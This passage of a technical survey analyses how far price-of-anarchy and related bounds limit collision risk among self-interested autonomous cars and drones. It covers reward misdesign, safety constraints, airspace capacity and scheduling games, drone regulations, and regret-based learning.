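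With only a few vehicles, an equilibrium can carry risk when the optimum carries none, which makes the ratio between their risks infinite. In the three-agent game, each resource costs its load *x*, which we can split into 1 for time and *x* − 1 for the risk from others. When all three agents take their long routes, the total cost is 15, with 9 for time and 6 for risk. When they all take their short routes, the total is 6, all for time. The overall ratio of 5/2 therefore combines a ratio of 3/2 for time with an infinite ratio for risk. The long routes are worse for both time and risk, so the agents aren't trading safety for speed. Taking the long routes remains an equilibrium even if the agents count only risk.

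Kleer and Schäfer (2017), in *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games*, study the range between these cases. In their model a lone agent on a resource pays 1 and each further agent adds ρ to everyone's cost there. For ρ of at least 1/2, the price of anarchy is

$$\frac{2\rho(1+\rho)+1}{\rho+1},$$

which is 2.5 at ρ = 1, about 20 at ρ = 10, and unlimited as the harm from others outgrows the fixed cost. The price of stability is $1+\sqrt{\rho/(\rho+2)}$, which never exceeds 2. If nothing but the risk from others counts, it is 1, because Rosenthal's potential Φ is then exactly half of the social cost and both are lowest at the same arrangement. For collision risk, then, a great deal can depend on which equilibrium the traffic settles into.

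### How much risk the bounds allow

The theorem of Zanardi and colleagues does limit risk, but in absolute terms. At an equilibrium, each driver's personal cost is at least $\alpha^*$ times that driver's proximity cost, so the total proximity cost *X* is at most a share $1/(1+\alpha^*)$ of the total cost *C*. For degree 1, combining this with the bound on *C* gives

$$X \le \frac{C}{1+\alpha^*} \le \frac{5+3\alpha^*}{(2+3\alpha^*)(1+\alpha^*)}\,C^*,$$

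where *C*\* is the optimal total.

| $\alpha^*$ | Bound on the price of anarchy | Ceiling on proximity cost, as a multiple of the optimal total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 0.24 |
| 99 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

The bound is a multiple of the optimal total cost, not of the optimal proximity cost. At $\alpha^*$ = 99, the total can exceed the optimum by about 1%, and proximity makes up at most 1% of the total. The permitted excess is therefore about as large as the whole proximity cost, so all of that cost might have been avoidable. The bound approaches 1 exactly as the weight of safety in the total approaches zero, so developers could probably lower it by programming their cars to give less weight to keeping their distance.

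The ceiling is also weak in practice. As an invented example, suppose the optimal total at an intersection is 10,000 vehicle-seconds per hour, $\alpha^*$ is 4, and an average crash counts as 5 million vehicle-seconds, or about 1,400 vehicle-hours. The ceiling is then about 2,430 vehicle-seconds per hour, which would permit a crash every 86 days at that intersection alone. If the cars' objectives counted a crash as half that much, the same ceiling would permit twice as many crashes.

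The smoothness argument can also compare risk with risk. Let *G* be the total personal cost at equilibrium, and let *X*\* and *G*\* be the proximity and personal costs at the optimum. In a nonatomic game where risk is proportional to traffic and personal costs are fixed, the argument behind the 4/3 bound gives $X + G \le X^* + \tfrac14 X + G^*$, and therefore

$$X \le \tfrac43\,(X^* + G^* - G).$$

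On the safe and fast roads, *X*\* is 2.5 hours and drivers save 5 hours of travel time at equilibrium, so the limit is 4/3 × 7.5 = 10 hours, which is exactly the crash cost at equilibrium. In such games, the crash cost can exceed 4/3 of its optimal level only if drivers gain something in return, such as a shorter trip. This guarantee is more useful than the ceiling, but it fails when there are few vehicles. In the three-agent game, the agents have both longer trips and more risk at the bad equilibrium.

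### Ratios and absolute losses

Adding the same large constant to both totals moves their ratio towards 1. In the one-sided merge from the first section, the selfish total is 6 seconds and the optimum is 4, so the ratio is 1.5. If an analyst counts both cars' entire half-hour trips, the totals become 3,606 and 3,604 seconds and the ratio falls to 1.0006, although neither car behaves differently.

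Shilov, He and colleagues make this point in *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) with an access road that every driver has to use before reaching a choice of route. Lengthening the access road brings the ratio closer to 1 without changing anyone's route. They propose comparing total savings instead of total costs, with each agent's saving measured from the cost at which it would give up the trip. This removes the arbitrary constant, but the ratio then depends on that give-up cost, which is hard to observe. On the safe and fast roads, the new ratio is 1.0025 if drivers would stay at home at a cost of 2 hours, and 1.25 if they would stay at home at a cost of 1.01 hours.

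The difference between the two totals is simpler because constants cancel. It is 2 seconds at the merge and 2.5 hours on the two roads. Using the difference also makes the known bounds more informative. Every driver on the two roads spends at least 0.99 hours, so we can subtract that first. This leaves one road that takes 0.01 hours and another that takes 0.01*x* hours, with an optimal total of 7.5 hours for 1,000 drivers. The 4/3 bound then limits the loss to a third of 7.5, or 2.5 hours, which equals the actual loss. Without the subtraction, the limit would be a third of 997.5, or 332.5 hours.

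*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) proposes another measure that constants do not affect: the multiple of the social cost that we would have to add to each agent's own cost before a social optimum became an equilibrium. At the merge, waiting raises the ramp car's own cost by 4 seconds compared with merging but lowers the social cost by 2, so the multiple is 4/2 = 2. This is equivalent to giving the other car's cost two-thirds the weight of one's own, or a politeness factor of 2/3. The multiple stays the same if the analyst counts the entire trip.

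None of these measures separates risk from time. The loss of 2.5 hours on the two roads is 7.5 hours of extra crash cost minus 5 hours of travel time saved. *Efficiency in Multi-objective Games* (Ismaili, 2015) keeps a separate ratio for each objective. In its model of the tobacco market, the worst equilibrium leaves consumers and the industry with 75% of the combined money they could have had, and consumers with 73% of the life expectancy. On the two roads, the cost ratios would be 0.995 for time and 4 for crash risk. But Ismaili shows that smoothness proofs do not work for such games. His algorithm instead needs a table of every possible outcome, which grows exponentially with the number of agents.

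Adding up different people's costs has a further problem. Equilibria depend only on how each agent ranks its own prospects, so multiplying one agent's payoffs by three changes nobody's behaviour. But it does change the price of anarchy, from 3/2 to 13/8 in an example from Shilov, Nax and Bolognani's *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026). They multiply the agents' gains over a baseline instead of adding them, which makes the choice of units irrelevant.

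Multiplying also gives more weight to harm that falls on one person. Suppose ten road users each gain 10 from travelling, and crashes cost them 9 in total. Their gains then add up to 91 however they share the harm, but the product of their gains falls to 39% of its original value if they share the harm equally and to 10% if one person bears it all. The choice between adding and multiplying can reverse a policy conclusion. Shilov and colleagues tested a toll in a small network with two travellers. The toll raised the ratio from 1.055 to 1.086 when they added the travellers' savings, but lowered it from 1.134 to 1.057 when they multiplied them.

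### Objectives that leave out the harm

So far the drivers have at least counted their own crash risk correctly. A policy is trained only against what its reward function penalises, and there is no accepted standard for what to penalise. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the main automotive safety standards do not define safety in a form that developers could build into a reward. Many reward functions subtract a hand-picked number only when the vehicle crashes, so a near miss scores as well as a safe pass.

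These penalties can be far too small. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculates how often a car could crash before various published reward functions would score leaving it parked above driving it. By the paper's estimate, even the function that tolerates the fewest crashes would score driving above staying parked for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. Small penalties have a practical purpose, because an unskilled policy can learn from a large one never to move. The paper suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves.

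Meir and Parkes (2016), in *Playing the Wrong Game*, extend the price of anarchy to drivers who minimise the wrong cost. Their *biased price of anarchy* takes the worst equilibrium of the game the drivers think they are playing, adds up its true cost, and divides by the lowest possible true cost. Let *c* be the true cost of a road per driver and *ĉ* the cost that drivers act on. Suppose the road carries *x* at equilibrium and *y* at the optimum. The smoothness inequality becomes

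$$x\,c(x) + (y-x)\,\hat c(x) \le \lambda\,y\,c(y) + \mu\,x\,c(x).$$

At equilibrium every driver is on a route that seems cheapest, so $\sum (y-x)\,\hat c(x)$, summed over all roads, cannot be negative. Adding it to the true total *C* gives

$$C \le C + \sum (y-x)\,\hat c(x) \le \lambda\,C^* + \mu\,C,$$

and the bound is λ/(1 − μ) as before. Suppose the true costs are linear and never more than 1 + δ times the perceived costs, while the perceived costs are never more than 1 + ε times the true ones. The bound is then

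$$\tfrac43\,(1+\delta)(1+\varepsilon).$$

This limits the damage to the total, but again not to the crash cost. Suppose the fast road takes 0.99 hours and has a true crash cost of 0.1*x*, but the cars' objective includes only a tenth of that crash cost. The cars then treat the fast road's cost as 0.99 + 0.01*x*, so they all take it, and the true total is 1.09. At the optimum, only 5% of them take it, and the total is 0.99975. The ratio of the totals is 1.09, within the bound of 1.45, but the crash cost is 400 times its level at the optimum. In general, if the cars' objective includes a fraction θ of the crash cost, and all the cars take the fast road but are just indifferent between the roads, the crash cost is 4/θ² times its level at the optimum.

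Exaggerating a danger can also raise the total cost. In one of Meir and Parkes's examples, one road always costs 1 and drivers believe that the other costs 2*x*, where *x* is the share of drivers who take it, so half of them take each. If the second road really costs only 0.2*x*, the total is 0.55, which is 2.75 times the 0.2 it would be if they all took that road. This ratio can grow without limit as the exaggeration grows, although both the real game and the imagined one have a price of anarchy of at most 4/3.

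Cars from different developers will have different errors. For linear costs, Meir and Parkes give a bound of 2(1 + δ)²(1 + ε)² that covers any mixture of errors of this size, or about 2.4 in the example with the undercounted risk. They also give a limit on how much one group of drivers can suffer because of the others. On Braess's network, a driver's cost is at most what it would be if everyone shared that driver's objective and traffic doubled. On networks built only by joining roads end to end or side by side, the limit holds without the doubling. It applies even if the other drivers are malicious, but only if harm depends on how many vehicles use a road, not which ones.

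Total cost can be higher when some drivers care about others than when all drivers are selfish. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020) describes networks where this happens. Earlier work had shown that it cannot happen on parallel roads that are open to everyone.

In games with few agents, the worst case can improve slightly when agents give less weight to the presence of others. Kleer and Schäfer find that the price of anarchy for linear costs falls from 2.5 to 2.155 if this weight is about 0.625 instead of 1. However, the price of stability rises from 1.577 to 2.013, and the price of anarchy grows without bound as the weight approaches zero.

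### People who are not players

Pedestrians and people under a flight path do not choose routes in these games, so no player's cost includes their injuries. Suppose drones can reach a depot in 10 minutes over a housing estate or in 11 minutes over a river, and each flight over the estate causes the residents expected harm equivalent to 10 minutes. All operators fly over the estate, which minimizes their total time, so the price of anarchy is 1 if the social cost includes only the operators. If it also includes the residents, each flight over the estate adds 20 minutes to the social cost, compared with 11 for the river route, and the price of anarchy is 1.82.

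The harm per flight is the same for one drone as for a hundred, so there is no congestion effect. When two similar vehicles collide, each operator bears half the harm, but here the operators bear none.

The biased price of anarchy can cover this case because Meir and Parkes let the analyst decide what the true cost includes. The true cost is at most twice the cost the operators perceive, and costs do not depend on traffic, so the bound is 2. If the harm to residents were ten times larger, the true cost would be up to 11 times the perceived cost and the bound would be 11. The accuracy of the bound depends on the analyst's estimate of the harm that the operators ignore.

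Adding the residents to the game as agents who can only stay where they are doesn't help. The agents' costs would then add up to the social cost, as ordinary smoothness requires. But a resident's hypothetical switch changes nothing, so the left side of the smoothness inequality would include all the harm to residents at equilibrium, while the right side would include only a fraction μ of it. For any fixed λ and μ, the inequality fails once that harm is large enough.

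A street can have few pedestrian injuries because people consider it dangerous and avoid walking there. Those people have lost the use of the street, but a social cost based on injuries leaves out that loss.

### Safety limits and safety first

Measuring absolute loss changes only how we assess the traffic, while a safety limit or a strict ranking changes what the cars do. The table shows the effect of the limit and of the ranking on the safe and fast roads, with *b* = 0.01 and 1,000 cars.

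| Rule | Cars on the fast road | Travel time (hours) | Crash cost (hours) | Total (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each car minimises its own total cost | 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| At most 500 cars on the fast road | 500 | 995 | 2.5 | 997.5 |
| At most 100 cars on the fast road | 100 | 999 | 0.1 | 999.1 |
| Each car puts safety first | 1 | 999.99 | 0 | 999.99 |

In a game with a safety limit, the relevant outcome is a *generalized Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can lower its own cost without breaking a constraint that all agents share. The constraint holds at every such equilibrium, even if the agents' objectives give risk the wrong weight. A limit of 500 cars also produces the optimum here, but only because the limit was set at the right number.

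The guarantee has drawbacks. Ruling out some switches can create more equilibria, and some of them may be very inefficient. For example, a car that already occupies a gap can keep it even if another car needs it far more. Agents also have no reason to stay well below a limit, so if the limit applies to each vehicle separately, the total risk can grow with the number of vehicles. The iterated best response algorithm in *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* starts from a set of plans that already satisfies every constraint, which may not exist if a car's brakes have failed. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises plans that break the constraints, so the size of the penalty matters again.

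Putting safety first needs neither a limit nor an exchange rate between seconds and injuries. The best equilibrium has the lowest possible collision cost when the two cars in each pair suffer equal harm, but the worst can include collisions that two drivers could have prevented together. Total cost can also stay high when risk is a matter of degree. In the last row of the table, one car has the fast road to itself, and the other 999 each spend an extra 36 seconds to avoid a risk that would be tiny if only a few of them joined it. The total is almost as high as under selfish driving. A slightly slower or longer trajectory is often slightly safer, so the second priority may rarely affect what a car does if it follows the ranking strictly. Games of ordered preference can avoid this problem by treating collision avoidance as a constraint that all agents share instead of as a ranked goal. *Approximate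 solutions to games of ordered preference* describes this approach as common.

A limit or ranking that covers only collisions between vehicles does not protect the residents of the housing estate. They need a separate limit, such as a maximum number of flights over their homes, and an authority that can enforce it on every operator.

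## Airspace: capacity limits, schedules and separation

Air traffic already depends on enforced limits. Controllers keep airliners a set distance apart, typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, even if that causes delay. They divide the sky into *sectors*, each with a capacity, the number of aircraft it may hold at once. Unlike road users, airlines file plans before departure, so planners can find many conflicts while the aircraft are still on the ground.

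An agent in an airspace game is also often an operator with many aircraft, which changes the size of the safety externality. In the gas model, a lone newcomer bears half of the expected harm it adds. Suppose instead that it belongs to an operator with a share *s* of the traffic. A share *s* of its encounters are then with the operator's own aircraft, and the operator bears all of that harm. It bears half of the rest, so in total it considers

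$$s + \tfrac12(1-s) = \tfrac12(1+s)$$

of the harm. That is 60% for an operator with a fifth of the drones over a city.

This assumes that operators pay for the damage they suffer and do no other harm. Seuken, Friedrich and Dierks (2021), in *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management*, point out that a serious accident might bankrupt a small company, leaving others with the cost. They also warn that an operator might fly costly detours just to fill airspace that a competitor needs.

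### Three layers of protection

The International Civil Aviation Organization divides conflict management into three layers (Hemmati, Ayalew and colleagues, 2025, *Conflict-Free Flight Scheduling Using Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing for Urban Air Mobility*). *Strategic deconfliction* changes routes or departure times before take-off. *Tactical separation* keeps aircraft the required distance apart in flight. *Collision avoidance* uses emergency manoeuvres when separation has failed.

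Operators make selfish choices mainly before take-off, when each independently plans and files the trajectory it prefers. Once airliners are in controlled airspace, a controller decides which of them turns or climbs. If that fails, their collision avoidance systems coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. The pilots therefore don't have to work out who gives way, as drivers do at an unmarked crossing. Drones that separate themselves have no controller, and each operator would rather the other's drone used battery power on a detour, so selfish choice also affects the tactical layer.

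Under strategic deconfliction, aircraft impose much less collision risk on one another, but they delay one another instead. Hemmati and colleagues simulated four to seven aircraft on crossing paths, each of which took off at the earliest time that kept it clear of those scheduled before it. The average delay rose from 17.4 seconds with four aircraft to 33.1 with seven. Divided by the number of other aircraft, the delay stayed between 5.5 and 5.8 seconds, so the delay per flight grew almost linearly with traffic, as the risk per vehicle does in the gas model.

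An aircraft responsible for its own separation can also plan for the worst case. In *Noncooperative Conflict Resolution*, Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry (1997) treat two aircraft as opponents in a game. Each looks for a manoeuvre that is safe whatever the other does within known limits, and they coordinate only if that fails. Im (2026) writes in *Noncooperative Coordination for Decentralized Air Traffic Management* that most research on resolving conflicts assumes cooperation or central enforcement instead.

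Suppose one aircraft follows another at 400 knots and cannot change speed for 15 minutes, while the leader may fly at anything from 360 to 440 knots. The follower could gain 10 nautical miles on the leader, so it must start 15 nautical miles behind to be sure of staying at least 5 behind. If the leader commits to staying within 10 knots of 400, a starting gap of 7.5 nautical miles is enough, and twice as many aircraft fit on the route.

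This guarantee holds whether or not the aircraft are at an equilibrium, and neither aircraft needs information about the other's objectives. A price of anarchy bound does not provide this protection against an unpredictable neighbour. But the guarantee covers only two aircraft, so avoidance can still set off chain reactions in dense traffic.

### When a route is full

Without capacity limits, all equilibria of a nonatomic routing game have the same total delay. In *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004) show that total delay can differ between equilibria when routes can fill up. They define an equilibrium as an arrangement in which nobody could switch to a faster route that still has room. The worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad compared with the optimum, even if delays are linear, but the best one still meets the bound that holds without capacity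 limits.

Their example of a bad equilibrium translates easily to airspace. One unit of traffic has to pass two sectors, A and B, each with room for half of it. Crossing a sector takes *x* hours when *x* units of traffic use it, so a full sector takes half an hour to cross. Flying around either sector takes an hour, and a detour around the whole area takes *M* hours.

If half of the flights cross A and go around B, and the other half do the opposite, every trip takes 1.5 hours. This is the optimum, and it is also an equilibrium, since both sectors are full. But suppose half of the flights cross both sectors. Their trips take only an hour, but they fill A and B, and everyone else has to take the detour. This is an equilibrium too, with a total of

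$$\tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac12\cdot M = \tfrac12(M+1).$$

With a detour of 10 hours, the total is 5.5 instead of 1.5, and the ratio grows without limit as the detour gets longer. Each flight that crosses both sectors takes up a place in each, and its operator has no reason to care about the flights it displaces.

The bound for the best equilibrium comes from the arrangement that minimises the potential while respecting every capacity. Let *x* be the traffic on a route segment in that arrangement, *y* the traffic there in the optimum, and *c* the segment's travel time. Correa and colleagues prove that

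$$\sum x\,c(x) \le \sum y\,c(x).$$

This inequality is the only fact about equilibrium that the proof of the 4/3 bound uses, so the best equilibrium still satisfies the bound when delays are linear. For the same reason, the nonatomic bounds for steeper delay functions also hold at the best equilibrium. The inequality fails at the bad equilibrium above. These results concern travel time and do not measure how safe a full sector is.

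Total travel time also depends on how an authority enforces the limit. In another of Correa and colleagues' examples, two units of traffic choose between a route that takes 1 hour and has room for one unit, and a route that takes 2 hours and has no limit. If flights reserve places on the short route, the total is 3 hours. If a queue enforces the limit, as when aircraft circle in a holding pattern, it grows until the short route also takes about 2 hours, and the total is 4 hours.

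A game with hard capacities may have no equilibrium. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) models air taxis and drones as a nonatomic game in which agents value destinations differently and some resources, such as landing pads, have fixed capacities. Nobody will use a resource that is over capacity, but one negligible agent can join a full resource without putting it over. On the two routes above, anyone on the long route would therefore want to join the short one even when it is full. If enough of them did so to exceed its capacity, everyone on the short route would want to leave. Correa and colleagues avoid this by treating a full route as closed, as a reservation system does.

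When no capacity limit is reached, the game of Su and colleagues always has an equilibrium, but it can be inefficient. In their example, nine units of travellers choose between two destinations, and 8.5 units go to the second at equilibrium, compared with 7 in the optimum. The optimal split reduces total delay from 307 to 286, and more travellers reach the destination they prefer. The paper characterises equilibria and optima but does not bound the ratio between them.

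### Sectors that delay flights to protect themselves

The agents can also be the sectors themselves. In the game of Im, Delahaye and colleagues (2025), in *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation*, each sector schedules some of the flights and can delay their departure by up to 30 minutes, in steps of 5. A sector's overload $L_i$ is the number of aircraft above its capacity, added up over time. Two aircraft too many for five minutes count as 10 aircraft-minutes. Sector *i* minimises

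$$J_i = L_i + \kappa \sum_{j\neq i} L_j,$$

where κ is between 0 and 1 and works like the politeness factor in the lane-change rule. The sectors take turns, and each picks the best delays for its own flights given everyone else's.

If κ = 1, all sectors have the same cost, so the total overload is a potential and the process must stop at a pure equilibrium. If κ is lower, there is generally no potential, because one sector's change can push another over its capacity. Im and colleagues therefore add a rule that no change may overload a sector at a time when it was within capacity. The list of overloaded sectors and times can then only shrink. As long as the list stays the same, the game does have a potential, namely

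$$\Phi = \kappa \sum_i L_i + (1-\kappa)\sum_i T_i,$$

where $T_i$ is the time that sector *i*'s own flights spend in it while it is overloaded. The list can shrink only a finite number of times, so the process always stops. It stops at an equilibrium in a limited sense, since a sector might still gain from a change that the rule forbids.

The process can stop while a sector is still overloaded. If κ = 0 and all the aircraft in that sector belong to other sectors, the overloaded sector can do nothing and the others have no reason to help. This can happen even with full cooperation. Suppose a sector has room for one aircraft at a time and each flight takes five minutes to cross it. Two flights are due at noon and a third at 12:05. A different agent schedules each flight and can delay it by at most five minutes.

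Delaying one of the noon flights moves the overload to 12:05, and delaying only the third flight changes nothing. No single agent can reduce the overload, but two together could remove it. Im's overview says that full cooperation eliminates overload, but the theorem shows only that an overload-free schedule, if one exists, minimises the potential.

An overload-free schedule is always an equilibrium, because every sector's cost is zero. If such a schedule exists, the best equilibrium has no overload. If there is also an equilibrium with some overload, the price of anarchy measured in overload is infinite.

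Im and colleagues tested the method on a month of flights through the 28 sectors of the Brest region in France. They compared it with a central optimiser that minimises total overload and with a first-come-first-served rule that takes flights in order of departure and delays each one until it fits. They assumed a capacity of 10 aircraft per sector, then repeated the test with 7.

| Method | Overload removed, capacity 10 | Overload removed, capacity 7 | Average delay per flight, capacity 7 |
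| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sectors with κ = 0 | 71% | 51.2% | 8.3 min |
| Sectors with κ of 0.000001, 0.5 or 1 | 99.0–99.3% | 80.2–80.6% | 14.2–14.3 min |
| First come, first served | 98.0% | 77.6% | 3.7 min |
| Central optimiser | 100% | 88.2% | 17.9 min |

With a capacity of 7, purely selfish sectors left about 4.1 times as much overload as the optimiser, and sectors with a positive κ left about 1.7 times as much. These ratios are for the equilibria that the process reached, and the worst equilibria could have higher ratios. With a capacity of 10, the optimiser left no overload, so the ratio is infinite even for sectors that removed 99% of the overload. With a capacity of 7, the optimiser took 62 to 71 times as long as the sectors with a positive κ.

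κ = 0.000001 works almost as well as κ = 1 because delay does not appear in the cost function. At the smaller value, a sector would not accept even one extra aircraft-second of its own overload to help the others. But it incurs no penalty for delaying flights to help a neighbour, so any positive κ gives it a reason to do so. An airline that pays for delay would need a much stronger reason. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much altruism operators would need.

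This also explains why the delays are so long. When the researchers added a second step to minimise delay without raising any sector's overload, the average delay for positive κ fell from about 14 minutes to 2.5. The central optimiser's average fell to 2.6. But the new schedule for positive κ may not be an equilibrium, and it spreads the delay less evenly across sectors. The Gini index rose from about 0.58 to 0.74, where 0 means all sectors have the same average delay and values near 1 mean one sector has nearly all of it. The index was about 0.71 for both first come, first served and the optimiser's refined schedule.

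Removing overload may do less for safety than these percentages suggest. Suppose a sector with a capacity of 10 holds 12 aircraft in one period and 5 in the next. Moving two flights to the later period removes the overload, but it reduces the number of pairs of aircraft that could come into conflict by only 13%, from 66 + 10 = 76 to 45 + 21 = 66. In the Brest data, traffic complexity hardly changed. The measure used, which includes density and variation in heading and speed, was on average 0.13% higher with κ = 1 than in the original schedule.

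### Reservations, auctions and signals

First come, first served did well in Brest, but the flights there did not compete for places in the queue. Seuken and colleagues argue that if reservations are free and can be cancelled, operators have an incentive to reserve as much airspace as possible, as early as possible. The rule can waste airspace even when operators are honest, because a surveyor who could fly at any time of day may book a slot weeks ahead and block an urgent delivery.

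An auction could give the slot to whoever values it most. *Privacy Preserving Mechanisms for Coordinating Airspace Usage in Advanced Air Mobility* (Maheshwari, Mendoza and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that uses an artificial currency, "air-credits", so that rich operators cannot buy up the airspace. Vehicles spend their credits on places in particular sectors at particular times. The aim is to find prices at which every vehicle gets its preferred trajectory among those it can afford, no sector exceeds its capacity, and only full sectors have a price above zero.

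Such prices may not exist, because a flight cannot be split into fractions. Suppose three sectors have room for one flight each, and each of three flights needs a different pair of sectors and is worth 3 to its operator. Any two flights share a sector, so only one can fly. The sector it does not use is empty, so its price must be zero. The other two flights each need that sector and a different one of the two in use, so each sector in use must cost at least 3 to deter their operators. The operator of the flight that takes place would then have to pay at least 6 for a flight worth 3.

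Maheshwari and colleagues first find prices for fractional flights, then rank the vehicles by the fractions they received and assign whole places in that order. The resulting allocation stays within the capacities, which reflect how many vehicles can stay safely separated in a confined space. But the auction only decides who gets the places, so if the regulator sets a capacity too high, an efficient auction will fill the sector to an unsafe level.

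A coordinator can also influence which equilibrium the agents choose, without charging anyone. In a *correlated equilibrium*, the coordinator picks an outcome at random and tells each agent what to do in it, and no agent gains by deviating if the others comply. In the merge game from the first section, a coin toss between the two pure equilibria ensures that the cars never both try to go ahead. The expected total cost is 3, half that of the randomised equilibrium.

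Finding the best correlated equilibrium is hard when there are many agents, because the number of joint choices grows exponentially. Im's method first computes a set of equilibria and then considers only mixtures of them. A mixture cannot have a lower expected total delay than its best equilibrium, but it can share the delay more fairly. In simulations of airlines competing for runway capacity, the method performed nearly as well as central control. Im also describes a trading auction in which airlines exchange credits until they agree on an arrival order.

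### Who has to give way to a drone

Drone rules settle some of these conflicts by assigning priority. For now, the main rule for small commercial drones in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Part 107. A drone must give way to all other aircraft and its pilot must keep it in sight, unless the FAA grants a waiver. Part 107 does not require drone operators to coordinate their flight plans with each other. The FAA has also proposed Part 108, which would cover routine flights beyond the operator's line of sight. The final version was still under review on December 3, 2026, four days before its legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

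Part 108 would reverse the priority in some cases. A crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone, except near airports and heliports, in the busiest controlled airspace, and over the most densely populated areas. This would give pilots a reason to install a transmitter. But a drone may be unable to detect an aircraft that does not broadcast, and the aircraft's pilot may not see a small drone in time, so in some encounters neither may be able to give way. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on these provisions. The Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

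The European Union's drone traffic rules, adopted in 2021 and in effect since January 2023, apply in areas that member states designate as *U-space*. A drone operator there must get each flight authorised by a service provider, which checks it against flights already authorised. Police, rescue and similar flights have priority, and the rest are first come, first served, the rule that Seuken and colleagues criticise. Crewed aircraft in uncontrolled U-space must broadcast their position. In controlled airspace, air traffic controllers keep crewed aircraft apart from drones by temporarily closing areas to them.

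Part 107 relies mostly on pilots to see other aircraft and move away, while U-space separates drones from each other before take-off. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that the delivery company Wing and the manufacturer Robinson Helicopter also differ on whether to separate aircraft before take-off or in flight.

Priority rules also fail when an operator ignores them. In January 2025, a privately owned drone flew into restricted airspace near a wildfire in Los Angeles and hit a firefighting aircraft, putting it out of service for several days. The owner's loss of a drone was much smaller than the public's temporary loss of the aircraft, so the owner's own risk was a poor measure of the total.

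### Is there a bound for collision risk in airspace?

Nobody seems to have proved a price of anarchy bound for collision risk in airspace. Correa and colleagues bound travel time, and Im and colleagues prove that their process stops but do not bound how much overload remains.

The closest result for airspace is a bound that Zanardi and colleagues proved for driving. Blocks of airspace at particular moments could replace the road cells in their model. Their proof requires every agent to commit to a whole trajectory in advance, which is unrealistic for cars but fairly realistic for filed flight plans. The bound of 2.5 for linear proximity costs should therefore apply to filed plans if each operator has one aircraft. The proof does not cover operators with several aircraft, because such an operator could add more than one to a block when it changes its plans.

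The bound would still depend on a fixed charge for using empty airspace. Most of the sky is empty, so this charge could make up nearly all of the cost, and the ratio would then barely reflect risk. Without the charge, the ratio could be infinite, as it is in the three-agent game.

Where strategic deconfliction works, no approved plan conflicts with another, so every equilibrium is equally safe as long as aircraft follow their plans. The remaining risk comes from aircraft that deviate because of wind, equipment failure or error, and it depends on how much room the plans leave between aircraft. An operator that saves a minute by planning to pass another aircraft at exactly the minimum distance breaks no rule, but leaves both aircraft less room if either one strays.

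## Learning that does not settle at an equilibrium

The bounds in the earlier sections mostly describe agents that have already reached an equilibrium. But a car that picks a route every morning, or an operator that files the same flights every week, has to find a good choice by trial and error while everyone else does the same, and their choices may never settle. Some of the bounds still hold if each agent learns well enough by one particular measure.

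### What vanishing regret guarantees

An agent's *regret* is how much worse it did over time than if it had always made the same choice, using the best one in hindsight. Suppose a driver switches between a bridge and a tunnel and averages 30 minutes a day, but would have averaged 28 by always taking the bridge. The driver's average regret is 2 minutes a day. Simple algorithms can bring an agent's average regret to zero in the long run, whatever the other agents do.

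Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, proposed defining selfish behaviour as vanishing regret, because equilibria can be very hard to compute and agents have no obvious reason to reach one. The *price of total anarchy* is the worst average social cost that such agents can incur, divided by the optimal social cost. For atomic congestion games with linear costs it is 2.5, the same as the price of anarchy.

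Roughgarden showed that every bound from a smoothness argument carries over in this way. Let $a^t$ be the agents' choices on day *t*, let $\bar C$ be the average social cost over *T* days, and let $R_i$ be agent *i*'s average regret. Then

$$\begin{aligned} \bar C &\le \sum_i \Big(\frac1T \sum_t C_i(a^*_i, a^t_{-i}) + R_i\Big) \\ &\le \lambda\,C(a^*) + \mu\,\bar C + \sum_i R_i. \end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the agent's choice in the optimum is one of the fixed choices that regret compares it with. The second applies smoothness on each day separately. Rearranging gives

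$$\bar C \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,C(a^*) + \frac{1}{1-\mu}\sum_i R_i,$$

and the last term disappears as the regrets vanish. For linear costs and few agents, the average cost is at most 2.5 times the optimum plus 1.5 times the total regret.

Agents can satisfy this condition and still cycle forever. In an example of Roughgarden's, four agents each choose one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5, and the cost of a resource to each agent using it is the number of agents on it. The agents cycle through all the arrangements that occupy exactly the three even-numbered resources or exactly the three odd-numbered ones, so two agents always share. Each agent's cost is 2 half of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. Always choosing the same resource would also have given it an average of 1.5, so no agent has any regret. But three resources are empty in every round, and the total cost is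 6 when it could be 4. If sharing a resource represents a near miss, one happens in every round.

The guarantee is also no stronger than the smoothness bound it is derived from. When a lone vehicle has no collision cost, the worst equilibrium can be infinitely worse than the optimum, and agents at that equilibrium have no regret.

### A learning rule that overshoots

A common learning rule can fail to bring regret down at all, even on a network where selfishness does no harm at equilibrium. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, consider a continuum of drivers with two routes. If *N* is the amount of traffic and a share *x* takes the first route, the routes cost

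$$\alpha N x \quad\text{and}\quad \beta N (1-x),$$

with costs scaled so that α + β = 1. The two costs are equal at *x* = β, which is therefore the equilibrium share. Call it *b*. The total cost, $\alpha N^2x^2 + \beta N^2(1-x)^2$, is lowest at the same share, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1.

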